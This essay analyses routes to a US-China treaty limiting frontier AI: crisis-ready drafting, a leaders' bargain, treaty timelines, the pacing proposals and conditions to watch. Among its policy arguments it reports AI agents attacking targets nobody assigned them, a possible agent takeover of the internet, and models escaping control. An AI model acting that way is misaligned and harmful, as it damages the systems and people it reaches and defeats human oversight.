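In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding propose starting with less sensitive subjects: farming, health, education, the environment and cybersecurity. They analyzed 714 policy documents from four international organizations and found that the organizations' approaches mostly complemented one another. This is weak evidence about China, because about 71 percent of the documents came from NATO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and China belongs to neither. Cooperation on crop forecasts would do some good, but it's hard to see how it would lead to limits on frontier models.

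### Draft now and sign after a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider binding limits close to impossible for now. Their Chatham House study, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the source of several objections described earlier, argues that international rules have more often come after disasters than from foresight. A sudden, visible shock can make doing nothing worse for governments than cooperating, and they may then accept what they had refused for years. But attention soon fades, and crises usually strengthen existing institutions instead of creating new ones, so governments should prepare before a crisis.

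The financial crisis of 2007–08 is their best case. All the major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit at once, and central banks already had the staff and powers to respond. Governments then made the G20 their main economic forum, created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on Basel III, rules that make banks hold more capital. Regulators now score the largest banks for the danger they pose, and a high score automatically brings closer supervision. Poorer countries also suffered from the crash but had little say in the new rules.

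The WannaCry attack of 2017 led to less change. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many hospitals had not installed it. Britain then centralized its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act or a plan for doing so.

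The study cites COVID-19 as a warning. The disease officially killed more than 7 million people, and estimates of the true toll start at 19 million. Yet governments quarreled over its origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the harm is undeniable and affects all the major powers about equally. It also helps if people already trust the experts in the field and an institution is ready to act.

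They recommend that governments draft treaties in separate parts, agreeing on duties and definitions now and choosing the parts that fit when a crisis comes. Their model is a draft limit on HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases, that existed for years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016. AI safety institutes should get money and a formal role in emergencies. National laws should give governments emergency powers under conditions set in advance, and courts should prevent abuse of those powers.

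Companies should build "circuit breakers" that stop a model from producing dangerous answers, and switches that shut the whole system down. They should also agree on how to alert governments. Officials should rehearse crises and open private diplomatic channels, and countries should prepare to investigate the causes of a crisis together so that they don't produce conflicting accounts. Wilkinson and colleagues also want help for poorer countries, so that others do not impose the new rules on them.

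Chernobyl, which the study mentions only briefly, supports the argument best. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. That summer diplomats at the International Atomic Energy Agency drafted a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that might affect other countries, and it entered into force on 27 October. They could work so quickly because the agency had published voluntary guidelines the year before. But the convention requires only a warning, and the first treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants themselves did not take effect until 1996.

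Preparation also helped in Syria. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the United States and Russia took only three days of talks to agree on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, because the chemical weapons treaty and its inspectors already existed. Syria shipped out the last of its declared stockpile within ten months, although it had hidden part of its program and used sarin again in 2017. The two powers were also disarming a weak third country, which is much easier than accepting limits on themselves.

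The study's own cases are less convincing as examples of how to reach a treaty. The Financial Stability Board and the Basel rules have no legal force. According to the study, WannaCry helped clarify the norms for states' behavior online, but UN experts had agreed on those norms two years earlier.

Wilkinson and colleagues also include no case in which a shock made two rivals arm faster. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 alarmed Americans into spending far more on missiles. The Cuban missile crisis helped produce the hotline and the test ban, but it also convinced Soviet leaders that they must never again be so far behind. The Soviet Union had a few dozen long-range missiles in 1962 and more than a thousand by 1970.

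An AI disaster might well resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crash. It would probably start with one country's model, so the other country could blame it. It could also leave no time to negotiate. Amodei wrote in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If that happened, governments would be trying to recover their own networks, and their diplomats could hardly meet to discuss a draft.

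Writing the draft is still worthwhile, since it takes little effort and would be useful even without a disaster. Relying on the disaster is much harder to defend, and Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best.

### Have the leaders strike a bargain

A bargain between Trump and Xi would reverse the usual order because the presidents would settle the main terms first, perhaps some relief from chip restrictions in return for verified limits on both countries' frontier models. Officials would then write the text, engineers would add the technical annexes, and each government would seek whatever approval it needed at home.

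Some proposals would require the leaders to agree on less. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), by the head of a security institute in Geneva, backs a "global compact" with shared definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and plans for a joint response. Before the September meetings, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to discuss loss of control over AI and ways to moderate the speed of its development, though it did not expect a treaty. The published results of Xi's visit mention AI's risks but not the speed of development.

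Leaders can make concessions that their officials cannot. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close in two days to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to limit American work on space-based missile defense to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Gorbachev later dropped that condition, and fourteen months after Reykjavik they signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

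A dispute over chips could prevent agreement on everything else, as the dispute over missile defense did at Reykjavik. This is why MacCarthy and Schonander oppose such a trade. A quick bargain could also be too vague to apply, as the Shenzhen understanding on military AI already seems to be. And it would depend heavily on two people, one of whom must leave office in January 2029.

The Toda Peace Institute would instead start at the United Nations, with a General Assembly process on verification. Countries vulnerable to biological and cyber attacks would have a central role in setting standards, and an international body would eventually certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. This would be fairer to other countries. But the Assembly cannot bind the United States or China, so the two would still have to reach their agreement elsewhere.

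### Treaties are slow and AI is fast

All of these plans take time. The table shows how long each treaty took, from an early proposal or draft to the day it became law. The starting points are debatable, since someone had usually suggested the idea earlier.

| Treaty | Starting point | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | India's call for a halt to tests, April 1954 | October 1963 | 9½ years |
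| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland's proposal at the UN, October 1958 | March 1970 | 11½ years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Lyndon Johnson's letter to Moscow, January 1967 | October 1972 | Nearly 6 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | British proposal, August 1968 | March 1975 | 6½ years |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | Reagan's offer, November 1981 | June 1988 | 6½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | American draft, April 1984 | April 1997 | 13 years |
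| New START | Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev's agreement to negotiate, April 2009 | February 2011 | Under 2 years |

The median is about six and a half years. At that pace, an AI treaty proposed in January 2027 would take effect in mid-2033. It could be in force by November 2028 if it moved as fast as New START, but New START's negotiators had decades of earlier treaties and inspections to draw on.

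The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Other forecasts are much later. A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May gave a median date of 2050 for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job. That test is broader, and the panel answered before the summer, when, by Amodei's account, AI began to advance much faster. Governments can't know which forecast is right, but they would be unwise to choose a plan that works only if the later one proves right.

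If the early forecast is right, only an agreement as short as the Chernobyl convention could be ready in time. If it moved as fast as that convention did, a duty to report serious AI accidents could take effect by the summer of 2027. The two governments could also agree to apply a longer treaty before ratifying it. International law allows this, and in 2013 Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention before it formally took effect there.

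The plans are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. Technical talks could produce the definitions and tests that a draft needs, researchers could try out the inspection equipment, and the presidents could approve the finished parts when they meet. It would make sense to do all of this at once, starting with the accident-reporting rule. The trade over chips would have to wait until inspections work, because Washington couldn't take the chips back.

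### The pacing proposals and what they say about China

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the letter says society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They left open when anyone should use those tools. They also didn't name the countries that should take part, but an international effort without China would leave out the developers closest behind the American ones.

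In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up work on its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. In Amodei's plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

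On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, admit outside evaluators, and wait before using a new model to improve the next one. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a government agency could block models that became too capable for their safeguards. Amodei had considered a cap on computing power for research but now prefers capability limits, because they reward companies for making models safer.

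Amodei opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In his second essay, he calls for cooperation with China on safety and welcomes the new incident line, but would keep the export controls. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also supports three bills on chip exports. In an earlier paper on where AI might stand in 2028, Anthropic likewise argued that democracies must lead and should not squander their advantage in computing power.

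The position is consistent, but it asks China to cooperate with a slowdown designed to keep China behind. Critics also attack it from opposite sides. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that slowing down helps China. Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that Amodei never shows how a small lead in models would turn into military domination. Bauschard adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to decide everything, Americans may not control it either.

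How much of its lead the United States would lose by waiting alone depends on how long the wait is. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has so far adopted 14 days for itself. If each day of waiting shortened the American lead of six to nine months by a day, two or three 90-day waits would erase it. In practice the lead would shrink by less, since researchers could keep working without the new model's help. The United States could therefore wait alone for a generation or two of models, but it would eventually need China to adopt a similar rule.

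### Six conditions and the signs to watch for

A treaty that limited frontier models would need six things, none of which fully exists in December 2026.

Both governments would have to believe in the same danger. They already share some fear of criminals with strong models. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by mid-July the US government was restricting Anthropic's strongest model to approved American users. The two governments differ more on loss of control, which Xi has warned about in general terms, while Trump has called the existential threat a hoax. They would show that they both believed in this danger if each held back a model made by one of its own companies and said publicly that it did so because the model might escape control.

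Verification would have to work against someone determined to cheat. Engineers have pilot equipment for checking known data centers but no reliable way to find small hidden ones. A convincing sign of progress would be a joint trial in which American and Chinese teams tried to fool each other's equipment in a working data center and published how often they succeeded.

The two sides have moved further apart on chips since Washington's November rule. A settlement could leave the controls in place. It could be a published schedule linking particular export licenses to steps inspectors could check, or a written promise to keep the safety talks going whatever happened to chip sales. The promise would be easier to get and would be enough for the early stages.

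The United States is closer to a majority at home than it was a year ago. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, Parekh reports. But any law needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The sign to look for in the United States is a frontier AI law that passes with many votes from both parties, and in China it is a public rule from the leadership that limits what Chinese laboratories may train.

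Governments would also need firmer control over private developers. In late September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

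Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race it wants to slow. Still, some companies have delayed or paused training without a law requiring it. Anthropic has delayed the next stage of training for its new model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September, by Parekh's account. Government control would be real once a regulator in each country had stopped a training run that the company wanted to continue.

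The last condition is an incident channel that stays open during disputes between the two governments. Neither appears to have announced that the channel is working. A published list of offices and a successful test call would show that it exists, but officials would have to keep answering calls during a crisis over Taiwan to show that it can last.
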